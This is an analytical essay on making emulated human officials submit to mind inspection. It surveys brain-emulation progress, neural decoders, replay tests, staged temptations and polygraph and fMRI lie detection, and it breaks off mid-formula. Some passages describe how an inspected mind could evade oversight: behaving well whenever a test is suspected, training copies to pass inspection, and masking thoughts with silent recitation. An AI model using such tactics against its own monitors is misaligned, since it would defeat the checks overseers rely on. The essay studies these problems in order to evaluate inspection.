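# Requiring emulated officials to submit to mind inspection as a condition of power

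## What it would mean to inspect an emulated official's mind

A whole brain emulation is a software copy of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has emulated a human brain, though writers have discussed since the 1990s what such copies might do to wages, war and government, and some have asked how anyone could trust them. A living brain is hard to observe, but an emulation's entire state is held in a computer's memory, where whoever controls the machine can record it. Some writers conclude that an emulation's power should depend on what the record shows. Inspectors would record and judge the internal states of an emulated official, meaning an emulation that holds public office or comparable power, and grant, continue or withdraw its power accordingly.

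This kind of inspection makes sense only for an emulation in a fairly strict sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) takes that sense from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can write in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there is none. Inspecting the diary model would therefore show how it produces sentences, but only an emulation's internal states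 bear on why the person acts.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness, the degree to which an emulation matches its biological original, as a separate quantity. It matters to an inspector even though the official is the emulation, whatever the original was like. Researchers have tried out their methods of reading thoughts and detecting lies on living brains, and those methods may fail unpredictably on a copy that differs from its original in unknown ways.

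### How far brain emulation has come

Emulating a brain requires recordings of its activity, a map of its wiring, and a model that combines the two. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons. By that standard, nobody has yet recorded a whole brain at the level of single neurons in any animal. The closest attempts covered about 80 percent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the roundworm *C. elegans*. These recordings lasted only minutes or hours, and most were too slow to catch individual spikes. Wiring maps, or connectomes, are further along, with complete ones for the worm and the fruit fly. The largest dense reconstruction in the mouse is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human sample is about the same size, and proofreaders have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

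Reconstructing one neuron cost an estimated $16,500 in the original worm project and around $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 each, reconstructing the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than fish neurons.

The best-known attempt to run a wiring map came after that survey. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up, published a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks, cleans itself and extends its proboscis to feed. According to AboutPharma's *Intelligenza artificiale, Eon Systems simula il cervello di una mosca*, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross presented it as the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce several distinct behaviours. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, sets out what the engineers had measured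 and what they had assumed. The map behind the fly covers 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses. The model that runs on it, which Philip Shiu and others at Berkeley published in 2024, takes from the map only which cells connect and how many contacts they share. The transmitter at each synapse was predicted from microscope images by machine learning. Every neuron in the model has the same firing threshold, time constant and membrane resistance, because nobody can measure these cell by cell. When researchers used light to activate the predicted cells in living flies, some of the model's predictions held and others did not. Shiu now works at Eon and also co-wrote the 2025 survey, so the field's benchmark and its most publicised product are not wholly independent of each other.

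*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) puts the Berkeley fly model at 127,400 neurons, about 91 percent of the mapped total, and accepts it as a whole-brain model with "highly simplified neuronal dynamics". But the model lacks most of what would distinguish this fly from another that had led a different life. In a human official, an inspector would be looking for that missing part, which includes what the person has learned, wants and plans.

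A fuller map followed in September 2026, when Google Research, the Janelia Research Campus and two universities released one of a male fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. Within days an engineer had connected a simulation of it to the video game *Doom*. La Nación's *Crearon la versión digital del cerebro de una mosca* reports specialists' warning that a connectome is a static map, not a functioning brain.

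For humans, there are plans and partial models. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap, considers a coarse model of the mouse brain feasible within five years and sets a twenty-year horizon for a functional "digital twin" of the human brain. A digital twin is a model fitted to a real brain and, in fuller versions, updated with new measurements. In November 2026, Stanford researchers announced a project to build one from data they will spend five years collecting. The Transmitter reported in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) that its usefulness and feasibility were open questions. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues argue in a recent review that measurement is the main obstacle, followed by computing power. According to The Brighter Side of News, in *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, they expect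 human twins to be hybrids that combine detailed microscopy for small regions, statistical estimates for larger ones and MRI scans for the individual's overall anatomy.

A hybrid, which fills gaps in the copy of a person's brain with population averages, might be very useful in medicine but would be poorly suited to inspection, because in those places the inspector would be reading the average person. Inspecting an emulated official therefore requires a much more complete copy than any present project aims to make. The evidence from flies shows only that a wiring map can drive some behaviour. The 2008 roadmap's estimates pointed to the middle of this century for a sufficiently complete human copy.

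### Why an emulation in office is a special case

Many of the limits on a bad ruler are biological. Rulers get tired, can be in only one place, depend on other people to carry out their orders, and die. *Whole brain emulation*, a problem profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that because digital people would not die or physically age, their existence could lock in one set of values for a very long time, in the worst case as a stable totalitarian state.

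In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) explains how copying emulations could remove a ruler's dependence on other people. Anyone holding a saved state of an emulation, a stored snapshot of it at one moment, could start any number of identical copies. A ruler could staff the army, the civil service and the police with billions of copies of one reliable person, and replace each with a fresh copy after a short spell of work, before experience could change its mind. There might be one such copy for every other resident. Shulman points out that a government could use this system to enforce a liberal democratic constitution as well as to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

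Soldiers' refusal to shoot protesters has clearly mattered in bringing down regimes. Decker goes further in *no we should not develop telepathy*, an essay against a company that is trying to read thoughts from brain signals, and claims that popular protest succeeds only when the security forces are unwilling to shoot. That is too strong as a law of history, but such refusal does depend on soldiers being different people. Copies of one officer, started from the same saved state that morning, would tend to refuse together or not at all.

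If a million emulated officials are copies of one saved state, a single inspection of that state could clear them all, so a thorough inspection would take little work per official. But a single mistaken pass would put a million abusers in office. An emulation on fast enough hardware also thinks faster than a living person, and one that ran a hundred times faster would live through a century between two annual inspections. And if an official never retires, there is no natural point at which someone else looks through the files.

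### Who has proposed inspection, and for what

Shulman comes nearest to proposing inspection of emulations, in a single sentence. Copies made from a saved state start with the same motives and loyalties, so their makers could get a clear picture of those loyalties by putting some copies through long psychological testing and "staged situations" (simulated events that the emulation may take for real), and by "direct observation of their emulation software". His paper is about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the sake of the group. The testing is meant to let the group rely on its own members, not to make officials accountable to the public. He offers no method for judging loyalty from software and no estimate of how often the judgment would be wrong. His remedy for later changes in loyalty is to delete the copy and start another.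 Most offices require officials to remember past decisions, so an official can't be reset in this way, and the public can rely less on the original test each year.

Robin Hanson, an economist who had been writing about emulations since 1994, replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He suspects that Shulman pictures a mind's values as a small static file that is easy to store and copy, and he sees no reason to believe that a large mind's values can be separated so neatly from the rest of it. Parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may also develop different values, and "detecting and eliminating value divergences might in general be quite expensive". He adds that evolution and culture have already done much to make people loyal to their teams, so making them more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and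 trade can provide, at lower cost, most of the coordination Shulman wants.

For public office, the corresponding reply would be that courts, auditors and elections can restrain officials without anybody knowing what the officials value. This objection is serious, but it is stronger against some inspections than others. Hanson gives no figures, says only "might", and is considering a whole population of copies whose values someone must keep aligned. An inspector would not need a complete account of one official's values to find out whether that official took a particular payment or plans to ignore a particular election result. If values are spread throughout the mind, as Hanson supposes, broad questions about character would be hard, perhaps impossible, to answer, but narrow questions about acts and plans might still be answerable.

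*Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) proposes vetting candidates for the first emulation before they are copied, because the copy will inherit the donor's personality and may never die. Researchers would screen volunteers by questionnaire and bar anyone with a conviction for violent crime or one of a list of psychiatric diagnoses. The remaining candidates would live together with the research team under observation, long enough for them to stop being on their best behavior. None of this screening involves reading a brain state. The paper also calls for lifelong monitoring of the emulation and for structures to hold it accountable, but doesn't specify what the monitors would examine.

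Two further arguments concern living people. Keller's *Don't Build Mindreading* argues that thought-reading technology mainly helps those who rule without consent. One commenter under the essay held nearly the opposite view, though weakly, and thought the great benefit of such technology would come from using it on people who seek power. The commenter suggested that society could require candidates for powerful positions to pass tests of whether they have good intentions, mean to do what they promise, and have no ulterior motives that the public ought to know about. Other readers doubted that the powerful would ever submit. The proposal covers testing before people take office, and the comment does not discuss what happens afterwards.

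The thought experiment *what if we could monitor human intent* describes a more elaborate system, set one or two centuries ahead. Everyone wears an interface or has one implanted, and it encodes intent and emotion as structured data but leaves out full thoughts and memories. Monitoring increases with a person's power, which the post calls a "responsibility gradient". Signals above a set threshold go into a permanent log, an AI reviewer examines them, and the system alerts the authorities if it judges intervention warranted. The post acknowledges that daydreams and dark humour can look like intent, that false alarms could ruin lives, and that somebody has to decide what counts as dangerous. It gives no error rates and no procedure for officials flagged by mistake.

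### The reference version

None of these fragments follows an emulated official from candidacy through a failed test to its consequences, and an assessment needs a version that does. In the reference version, inspectors examine any emulation that seeks office before it is appointed. While it is in office, they inspect it again at regular intervals, measured in the time the emulation experiences rather than calendar time, and after incidents such as an unexplained payment or an order beyond its legal powers. An official who fails is suspended, and an ordinary investigation begins, with documents and witnesses. Failing does not by itself lead to conviction or dismissal. Every inspection is limited to past or intended abuse of power and does not cover opinions or party loyalty.

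Suspending an official who fails inspection, then investigating, is a deliberately moderate form of the idea. Immediate and final removal would be tolerable only if the test were far more accurate. If inspection only produced advice that voters could ignore, its accuracy would matter less, but the inspection would also matter less. Suspension gives an innocent official a way back, though somebody else holds the power in the meantime.

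To reach a finding, an inspector needs a record of the emulation's internal states and a decoder, which is a procedure that turns recorded brain activity into a statement about what the person thinks, knows or intends. Running a brain as software supplies the record but not the decoder, and writers on emulation differ over how much it would help with decoding. An 80,000 Hours profile suggests that emulations could be easier to interpret than other human-level artificial intelligence, since people have long experience of understanding human minds. But it also allows that the first emulations may depend only on advances in scanning and computing, not in neuroscience. Engineers could then copy a brain without understanding it, and inspectors would have a perfect record but no way to interpret it.

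However the decoder works, two numbers describe how well it sorts people. Sensitivity is the share of guilty people it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent people it flags. Both are needed, because an inspector who flagged everybody would have a sensitivity of 100 percent. Nobody has either number for an emulation. The available figures come from brain-imaging experiments on living subjects and from polygraph examinations, which, as Decker notes, governments already use to screen staff who handle classified intelligence. Both methods use far less detailed records than an emulation would provide, so in principle an inspector of emulations could do better. Only tests on emulations could show whether more detailed records would raise sensitivity without raising false positives.

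Even with good numbers on inspection, we wouldn't know how it affects the people who hold power. It might deter abuse, since an official who expects an inspector to find a bribe has a reason not to take it, and one who would have drifted into abuse may never start. It might also favor skilled concealers, people who abuse power, or would, and who pass inspection at least about as often as honest people. They have little to fear from the test, while a few honest officials fail by bad luck at every round and lose time, reputation or their office. Both effects can occur in the same government, leaving fewer opportunists but a larger share of concealers among the remaining abusers. The outcome then depends on how many of each there were at the start and how much harm each does.

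Emulation makes it harder to dismiss the second effect as a matter of a few gifted liars. Shulman describes how the makers of emulations could raise productivity by training thousands or millions of copies of one person in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. A faction that wanted its own candidate in office could use the same method to select for copies that pass the inspection, if it had a reasonably accurate imitation of the inspection to practise on. The resulting candidate would pass, but inspectors could not tell from the pass alone whether the training had produced an honest official or a better concealer.

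## What an inspector could read from a running emulation

How much an inspector can learn about a bribe or a secret plan depends first on the quality of the signal, and the instruments now used on people give poor signals. A polygraph usually records breathing, sweating, pulse and blood pressure. Mecacci and Haselager (2017) point out in *Identifying Criteria for the Evaluation of the Implications of Brain Reading* that such instruments typically detect only a generic physiological change that goes with strong emotion. The examiner learns that a question upset someone, but not what the person thought on hearing it.

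Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) comes closer to thought because it tracks the blood flow that rises where neurons have been active, but its images are still coarse and delayed. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* (Tang and Huth, 2026) used scans that took one image every two seconds and divided the brain into cubes 2.6 millimetres wide. At the density of the mapped sample of human cortex, each cube would contain about 280,000 neurons. Blood flow also lags several seconds behind the neurons, while a speaker says two or three words a second, so a single image mixes responses to many words.

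An inspector can read the state of a running emulation directly. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, describe a brain model as a set of variables and parameters, with rules for how the variables change. The software applies the rules in small steps of simulated time and has interfaces for reading out the state and feeding in stimuli. At the end of each step, every variable has a definite value, which an inspector can store without disturbing the emulation.

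The record is complete only for the model that the engineers chose. The 2008 roadmap listed eleven levels of detail, from individual molecules up to a single equation for a whole population of neurons. If an emulation works without tracking molecules, the official's mind does not depend on them, and leaving them out of the record hides nothing about that mind. But missing detail may hide part of the official's past. Linssen and Koene note that software tracing a brain's wiring misses some synapses, and that such omissions could erase or distort memories. An emulated official might have no memory of a bribe that the original person took, and its record would then contain no trace of the bribe.

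### Access without understanding

An inspector could read from the record that a given cell fired in a given millisecond. The record would not show which of the 86 billion cells take part in an intention to rig a tender, and engineers who had only copied the brain would not know either. In *The Age of Em*, a book-length forecast of an economy run by emulations, Hanson (2016) assumes that complex brains will still be poorly understood when emulations arrive, so nobody will be able to usefully reorganise one beyond a limited set of tweaks. The same lack of understanding would prevent an inspector from looking up what an emulation wants.

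Researchers' understanding of brains would probably improve quickly once emulations existed, but the first emulated officials would take office while it was still poor. Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody can yet infer a brain's function directly from its structure, and that passive recordings are often not enough to determine how a model should behave. They want experiments that disturb chosen cells and record the effects. Such experiments are slow and limited in a living brain, but in an emulation a researcher could silence any cell, see what changes, restore the saved state and try the next one.

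Inspectors could manage without a theory of the brain if they had a working decoder, and researchers already build decoders without such a theory. They record brain activity while a person is in a known mental state, use statistics or machine learning to link mental states to patterns of activity, and apply the resulting decoder to new recordings. Ienca (2026), in *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, calls every such decoder "a model-mediated hypothesis about meaning" and compares using one to a trained reader making sense of unfamiliar handwriting.

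This procedure needs examples whose meaning the researchers already know. When a subject listens to a story, they have the text. They have no comparable record of an intention to abuse office, since people rarely announce one. Volunteers could pretend to plan a fraud, but their brain activity may be quite different from that of someone actually planning one. The saved states of officials whom documents and witnesses later proved corrupt might be a better source, though a decoder trained only on officials who were caught might miss more careful ones.

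Hanson argues that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching areas of their brains into matching states of activity. An inspector who was also an emulation might then have the same passing thoughts as the official, with no need for a decoder. This ought to work best between copies of the same person, whose brains match closely, but a copy of the official would hardly be an independent inspector. By Hanson's own account, the method would also reach only surface thoughts.

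### What decoders do with living brains

Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin published the best-known decoder of continuous language in 2023. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three members of the laboratory each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. The team used these brain recordings to build a separate decoder for each person. The decoder generates candidate word sequences, predicts the brain response each sequence would produce, and keeps those whose predictions best match the scan.

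UT Austin News' *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023) reports that the decoder's output closely matched the meaning of the original about half the time. Its word error rates were 0.92 to 0.94, which Matuschak, in a reading note on the preprint, calls misleading for a decoder of meaning. Word errors would still matter to an inspector. When a subject heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet", which keeps the topic but changes the person. An inspection may depend on whether the official was thinking "I took the money" or "she took the money".

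The decoder also needed willing subjects. One person's decoder gave unintelligible results on another person's brain, and subjects could defeat their own by naming animals or silently telling a different story. Later decoders need less training on each new person, but they still need consent. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, trained decoders on two people who had heard ten hours of stories, then transferred them to a third by comparing how all three responded to 70 minutes of silent films. The transferred decoder scored 8.3 standard deviations above chance, against 15.3 for one trained on ten hours of the third person's own data. By 2025 the group could adapt its decoder to a new user with about an hour of training, according to Airhart (2025), in *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia*. The new subject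 still had to agree to lie in the scanner and watch, but somebody who agrees may not realise that the data will help others decode language from their brain, which Tang and Huth raise as a threat to mental privacy.

Electrodes in the brain give a much sharper signal. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) studied four people with paralysis who had implants in the area that controls speech. Three of them silently spoke sentences shown on a screen. The team trained a decoder on up to an hour of this inner speech, plus earlier recordings of the same people trying to speak aloud. With a 50-word vocabulary, the decoder got 14, 24 and 33 percent of words wrong for the three participants. With a 125,000-word vocabulary, tested on two of them, error rates ranged from 26 to 54 percent.

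Kunz and colleagues then looked for inner speech that nobody had requested. As participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, a decoder restricted to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on. The participants had agreed to the experiment but had not been asked to say anything in their heads, so the decoder was picking up private thought. When the team asked participants to think about a favourite food or film quote, the output was mostly gibberish. The researchers chose not to publish it because they could not tell how far it reflected the participants' thoughts. They write that nobody has yet decoded complete, intelligible sentences from free-form thinking.

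Several results from 2026 use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the skull, millisecond by millisecond. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), Zhang, Levy and colleagues recorded nine people for ten hours each as they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. Their system got 39 percent of words wrong on average, and for the best subject it reproduced half the sentences with at most one wrong word. The subjects were moving their fingers to type the text that the system recovered. Imagined speech is much harder to recover with MEG. In *Zero-Shot Imagined Speech Decoding via Imagined-to-Listened MEG Mapping* (2026), Maghsoudi and Shamma still rank it among the field's most challenging problems, partly because nobody knows exactly when an imagined word occurs. Even for words that subjects hear, the benchmark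 in *MEG2text* (2026) gives the decoder each word's start time and has it rank fifty candidates.

These scores don't form a single scale of progress towards mind reading. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), whose lead authors work at a company called Uploading Inc, does not pool them because picking a word from a list, transcribing a sentence and recovering its meaning are different tasks. Decoders recover exact words best when a person is trying to express them, as in typing or attempted speech. *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns* (Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong, 2026) attributes this to the motor neurons that drive the vocal tract, which are only weakly active without a deliberate attempt to speak. An inspector would need the signals that carry meaning, which are active whether or not a person intends to communicate,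 but the text researchers have decoded from them so far is imprecise.

Decoding an emulation should mostly avoid the weaknesses that come from blurred signals and scarce data. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, so each doubling brought a similar gain, and emulations could double the data many times. A thousand copies that each listened to 16 hours of stories would yield 16,000 hours of labelled recordings, though this ignores what those copies would be owed. Training would also depend less on cooperation, because the software could store the data a decoder learns from by recording everything an official hears and says at work alongside its brain states.

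A sharper signal would not supply examples of secret intentions, though, or put all thought into words. Kunz and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how much people think in language. One of their participants could memorise a sequence either in words or as a picture, and when she used the picture, the speech area carried less information about the sequence. An inspector of emulations could also look at the visual areas, but would need another decoder for them.

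### Four kinds of readout

An inspector can continuously record an emulated official's states, and everything it sees and hears, while it does its ordinary work. Storing every state would be expensive. Even one bit per neuron per millisecond, recording only whether the neuron spiked, comes to nearly 11 terabytes for each second the emulation experiences. Snapshots are cheaper, and Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to archive a copy of themselves at least every five subjective minutes. If the software also logs each input and each random number it draws, an inspector can recompute the minutes in between exactly. Hanson expects such archives to help courts establish what somebody knew and intended.

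A complete log would be hard to search. An inspector who does not know when a plan was formed must look through years of thought for something whose form nobody can specify in advance. Thoughts about bribery prove little, since an honest official in charge of preventing it has them often. Present decoders also read activity, whereas memories are probably stored in the strengths of synapses. This year's recording would therefore miss a plan that an official settled on last year and has not thought about since.

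An inspector can narrow the search by questioning the official while recording the emulation. The inspector might ask whether the official met a certain contractor, then examine the brain states of the next few seconds along with the spoken answer. Knowing the moment and subject of a thought makes it much easier to decode, but the question itself can prompt the thought, since anyone asked about a bribe will think of one. Horikawa faced a version of this problem in *Mind captioning* (2025), which used a decoder to produce written descriptions of videos that people were recalling. Each person had first read a prompt naming the video, and because the blood flow he measured responds slowly, he could not fully separate the effect of reading from that of recall. An emulation would give exact timing, but understanding a question and remembering the answer may still overlap.

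An inspector could ask an emulated official about a suspected abuse and compare the brain's response with its responses to similar questions about events that never took place. fMRI lie-detection experiments test whether such comparisons can expose lies. If a question is clumsy, the inspector can restore the emulation to its state before the session and ask again without the official remembering the first attempt, which is impossible with a living person. An official can still distort the response by silently reciting animal names, though the inspector may be able to see the recital. Questioning also cannot uncover an abuse that nobody has thought to ask about.

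An inspector can test why an official did something by rerunning the emulation from a saved state, without having to decode the official's thoughts. Suppose a minister awarded a contract to a firm that had earlier paid off her debts. The inspector loads the state saved just before she learned of the payment, feeds in the same documents and conversations, and checks that she makes the same award. Then he runs it again without the message about the debts. If the contract now goes to a cheaper bidder, learning of the payment changed her decision.

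Replaying the decision once without the debt message may not show whether the message influenced it. A brain may be sensitive enough that a trivial change, such as a different greeting in one email, would sometimes alter a close decision, and Linssen and Koene warn that even the numerical precision of the software can have a large effect on how a network behaves. The inspector would therefore also have to make many irrelevant changes and count how often the award comes out differently. If one irrelevant change in three alters the award, a single changed result without the debt message is weak evidence that the message mattered. The recorded conversations also stop fitting as soon as the minister says something new, because her advisers' stored replies answer what she said the first time. From then on, the inspector needs copies of the advisers, or actors to play them.

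Replaying the emulation can show that the payment affected the official's decision, but not that she knew it did. She might have favoured the firm out of unexamined gratitude, which many legal systems would treat differently from a bargain. An inspector also cannot easily change an intention and observe the effect, because he would have to know which of the emulation's states represent it.

### Staged situations and the suspicion of being tested

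An inspector can also stage a situation to test what an official would do. The inspector starts a copy from the official's current state, presents it with an event such as an offer of money or an order to delay an election, and watches how it responds. Like replay, this requires no decoder. Since each copy starts fresh, the inspector can run the scene a thousand times with small variations and measure how often the official gives each response. If 30 copies in a thousand take the money, the inspector has an estimate of how likely the official is to accept such an offer, which a character reference could not provide. But the results cover only the temptations the inspector thought to stage, and only the official as it was on the day of the copy.

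In Hanson's scenario most emulations work in virtual offices, so a false office is easy to build. Filling it with people is harder, because Hanson expects intelligent artificial characters to be prohibitively expensive. A convincing briber would therefore have to be another emulation, whom somebody must run and instruct. Hanson also expects emulations to be able to verify the identity of those they deal with in most cases, so anyone staging the scene would have to forge that verification.

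The greater difficulty is that officials would know about the practice. Hanson supposes that emulations agree to be placed occasionally in simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. When something unusual happens, they suspect a simulation, and he thinks this makes them especially loyal and reliable in such situations. He has no observations to support this prediction, which applies ordinary social science to an imagined world, but a simple model shows the reasoning. An official would gain G from a real bribe and lose L if the offer turned out to be staged, and it estimates the chance of staging as p. Ignoring the risk of getting caught over a real bribe, a purely self-interested official accepts only if (1 − p)G > pL, or equivalently p < G/(G + L). If L is nine times G, any suspicion above 10 percent is enough to make it refuse.

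So a purely self-interested official and an honest one would both refuse the staged bribe, and the inspector would learn little about which was which. The same suspicion would make the self-interested official refuse real bribes, as long as they looked no more genuine than the staged ones. For a public that cares mainly about conduct, that might be a good trade. But suspicion would be least dependable as a deterrent to the worst abuses. An official offered the chance to seize power permanently might value success as much as it feared exposure, and by the same formula it would hold back only if it thought the offer at least as likely to be simulated as real. On Hanson's account, the official should be suspicious, because such an offer would be among the most unusual events of its life. But a staged coup needs a cast of generals and ministers, and an official who knew how many resources that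 would take might conclude that the offer was real.

An inspector could try to save the test by discarding the runs in which a copy suspected it was in a simulation. Detecting that suspicion would again require a decoder, though suspicion is easier to label than most mental states. The inspector can tell some copies that they are in a simulation, tell others nothing, and train the decoder on the difference. But the copies that were told are certain, so the decoder might miss a copy that only suspects.

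## From brain activity to a finding of deceit

A record of an emulated official's brain states does not by itself show that the official lied, even if a decoder can turn some of those states into rough sentences. Examiners of living people look for deceit by comparing the response to the question that matters with the response to another question, and they treat a certain kind of difference as a sign of lying. The finding's reliability depends on what else could have caused the difference.

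### Accusations and multiple choice

The National Academies' *Lie Detection and the Polygraph* describes the question formats that polygraph examiners use. The oldest format compares a person's reaction to an accusation, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with her reaction to an irrelevant question, such as "Is today Monday?" But an innocent person may well react more strongly to the first question simply because it is an accusation. The comparison question test therefore replaces the irrelevant question with one that should trouble innocent people too, such as "Have you ever stolen a small object from your place of work?" Examiners presume that an innocent person will worry more about this question than about a crime she can truthfully deny, and that a guilty person will worry more about the crime. They therefore treat a stronger reaction to the accusation as a sign of deceit and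 a stronger reaction to the comparison question as a sign of honesty.

The test therefore depends on a guess about what innocent and guilty people fear. An innocent official who will lose her office if she fails has good reason to fear the accusation. Her reactions also depend on the examiner, who chooses the comparison questions in an interview before the test and may use that interview to convince her that the machine catches every lie.

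The concealed information test looks for recognition instead of fear. In a burglary case, the examiner asks where the burglar got in and reads out five possibilities: the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony and a room on the second floor. Only the investigators and people with direct knowledge of the burglary know the right answer. If a suspect who denies all knowledge reacts most strongly to the right answer to several such questions, the examiner concludes that he is hiding what he knows.

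An innocent person who finds all five options equally striking has a one in five chance of reacting most to the right one. Over six such questions, the chance of doing so at least four times is about 1.7 percent. An examiner can therefore estimate in advance how often innocent people would fail, as long as the details have not leaked. The comparison question test doesn't allow this calculation, because nobody can work out how strongly an innocent person should react to an accusation.

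But the concealed information test works only if the examiner already knows the details of a particular event, so the National Academies rule it out for ordinary security screening. In the reference version of inspection, it could help after an incident such as an unexplained payment, when the inspector knows the amount, the bank and the intermediary's name. Even then, recognising these details would not prove guilt, since an official who had investigated the payment would recognise them too.

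When officials are inspected before appointment or at regular intervals, nobody knows of any abuse to ask about, so only the comparison format is available and the questions have to be broad. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why broad questions lower accuracy. Two people who have committed the same minor infraction may disagree about whether a general question covers it, and so react quite differently. Asked "Have you ever used your office for private gain?", one minister may think of a free concert ticket, while another who accepted the same ticket may think of nothing. All the polygraph studies that the Council found acceptable dealt with specific past incidents. To catch an abuse before it happens, an inspector would have to ask about plans, and those studies did not test how well that works.

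### No response belongs to lying alone

The Council's more basic objection is that the bodily responses a polygraph measures are "not uniquely related to deception". Many mental and physical processes change them, including some that people can control on purpose. Fear of a false accusation can produce the same chart as fear of exposure. The Council still concluded that when people have not trained to beat the test, polygraph tests about specific incidents do much better than chance, though far from perfectly.

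Brain imaging might escape this objection, because it could detect the thinking that a lie requires and not only the emotion that goes with it. A liar usually has to keep two versions of events in mind and hold back the true one. Andrew Kozel and colleagues tested the idea in 2005 with a mock theft. Each subject took either a ring or a watch, hid it in a locker, and then denied in the fMRI scanner having taken either. The denial was a lie about one object and the truth about the other, so the researchers could compare the two in the same brain. They developed their method on one group and then used it on 31 new subjects, identifying the stolen object for 90 percent of them, when guessing would have been right half the time. But every subject had taken something and lied about it, so the result doesn't show how often the method would accuse an innocent person.

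In another 2005 experiment, Christos Davatzikos and colleagues scanned 22 people who denied holding one playing card and admitted holding another. A computer trained on some subjects' scans told lies from truths in the others with 88 percent accuracy. But the subjects pressed the button for admitting far less often than the one for denying, and the brain responds differently when it selects a rare action, so the computer may have learned to recognise the rare button press. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* points out that researchers often claim accuracy of 90 percent or more, but they get it under controlled conditions with willing and reasonably relaxed subjects.

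Across 23 fMRI studies of lying, several frontal and parietal regions showed increased activity during lies more often than chance would explain, but none did so in all or nearly all of the studies. These regions also serve attention, memory and self-control. Jonathan Hakun and colleagues had three people pick a number and then showed them a series of numbers. The frontal and parietal regions responded more to the chosen number both when the subjects lied about it and when they merely looked at it. Matthias Gamer and colleagues had people memorise a banknote and a playing card, then press a button whenever any picture appeared. The subjects had no chance to lie, but frontal areas identified in lie-detection studies still responded more to the memorised items.

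*Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* calls the underlying error reverse inference, or taking activity in a brain region as proof of a particular mental process. That would be valid only if the region were active in no other process, but each region takes part in many. The Council's objection therefore still applies to imaging, though imaging has given researchers far more signals in which to search for an exception.

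An emulation's record would give inspectors even more to examine, and some fine pattern might occur only in lying, but nobody knows whether there is one. Lying may just be ordinary memory, planning and self-control used to mislead somebody. Shen, in *Neuroscience, Mental Privacy, and the Law*, quotes Michael Pardo and Dennis Patterson's argument that what counts as a lie is a conceptual matter, with behavioural criteria, so no brain state is sufficient for one. An actor and a swindler may both say "the money is safe" while thinking that it's gone. To distinguish them, an inspector would need to decode what each was trying to make the listener believe.

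### Telling lies from selfishness

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, designed an experiment to find out what a lie decoder had learned. They scanned 40 people and analysed 33, leaving out seven who had made the same choice nearly every time. In each round, the subject saw two ways of dividing money with another player, for example $10 for herself and $7 for the other, or the reverse. She then sent a message to the other player, who had to choose without seeing the amounts. In the deception game, the message made a claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B". In the control game, it only expressed a wish, such as "I prefer that you choose option A". The payoffs were the same in both games, so a subject could be equally selfish in either, but she could lie only in the deception game.

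Unlike the subjects in most earlier experiments, these people decided for themselves whether to lie. They recommended the option that favoured them in 54.6 percent of rounds when this required a lie, and in 61.9 percent when it did not.

The researchers trained a decoder on 32 subjects and tested it on the 33rd, repeating this until they had tested it on every subject. They gave the decoder two scans of the test subject, one averaged over her lies and one averaged over her truthful messages. It picked out the lies for 26 of the 33, or 78.8 percent. An inspector would usually care about one particular answer, and on single messages the decoder did much worse. Given a random lie and a random truthful message, it ranked the lie as more deceptive 56.6 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing.

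The researchers then applied the same decoder to the control game, in which nobody could lie. It separated selfish from generous choices about as well as it had separated lies from truths, scoring 69.7 percent on the averaged scans and 55.4 percent on single messages. It could not distinguish lies from merely selfish messages better than chance.

Part of the error could be corrected. The decoder multiplies the activity at each point in the brain by a weight and adds up the results. Let *b* be the list of weights, and let *c* be a list showing how strongly the activity at each point goes with selfish choices in the control game. The corrected weights are

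*b′* = *b* − *k* × [(*b·c*) / (*c·c*)] × *c*

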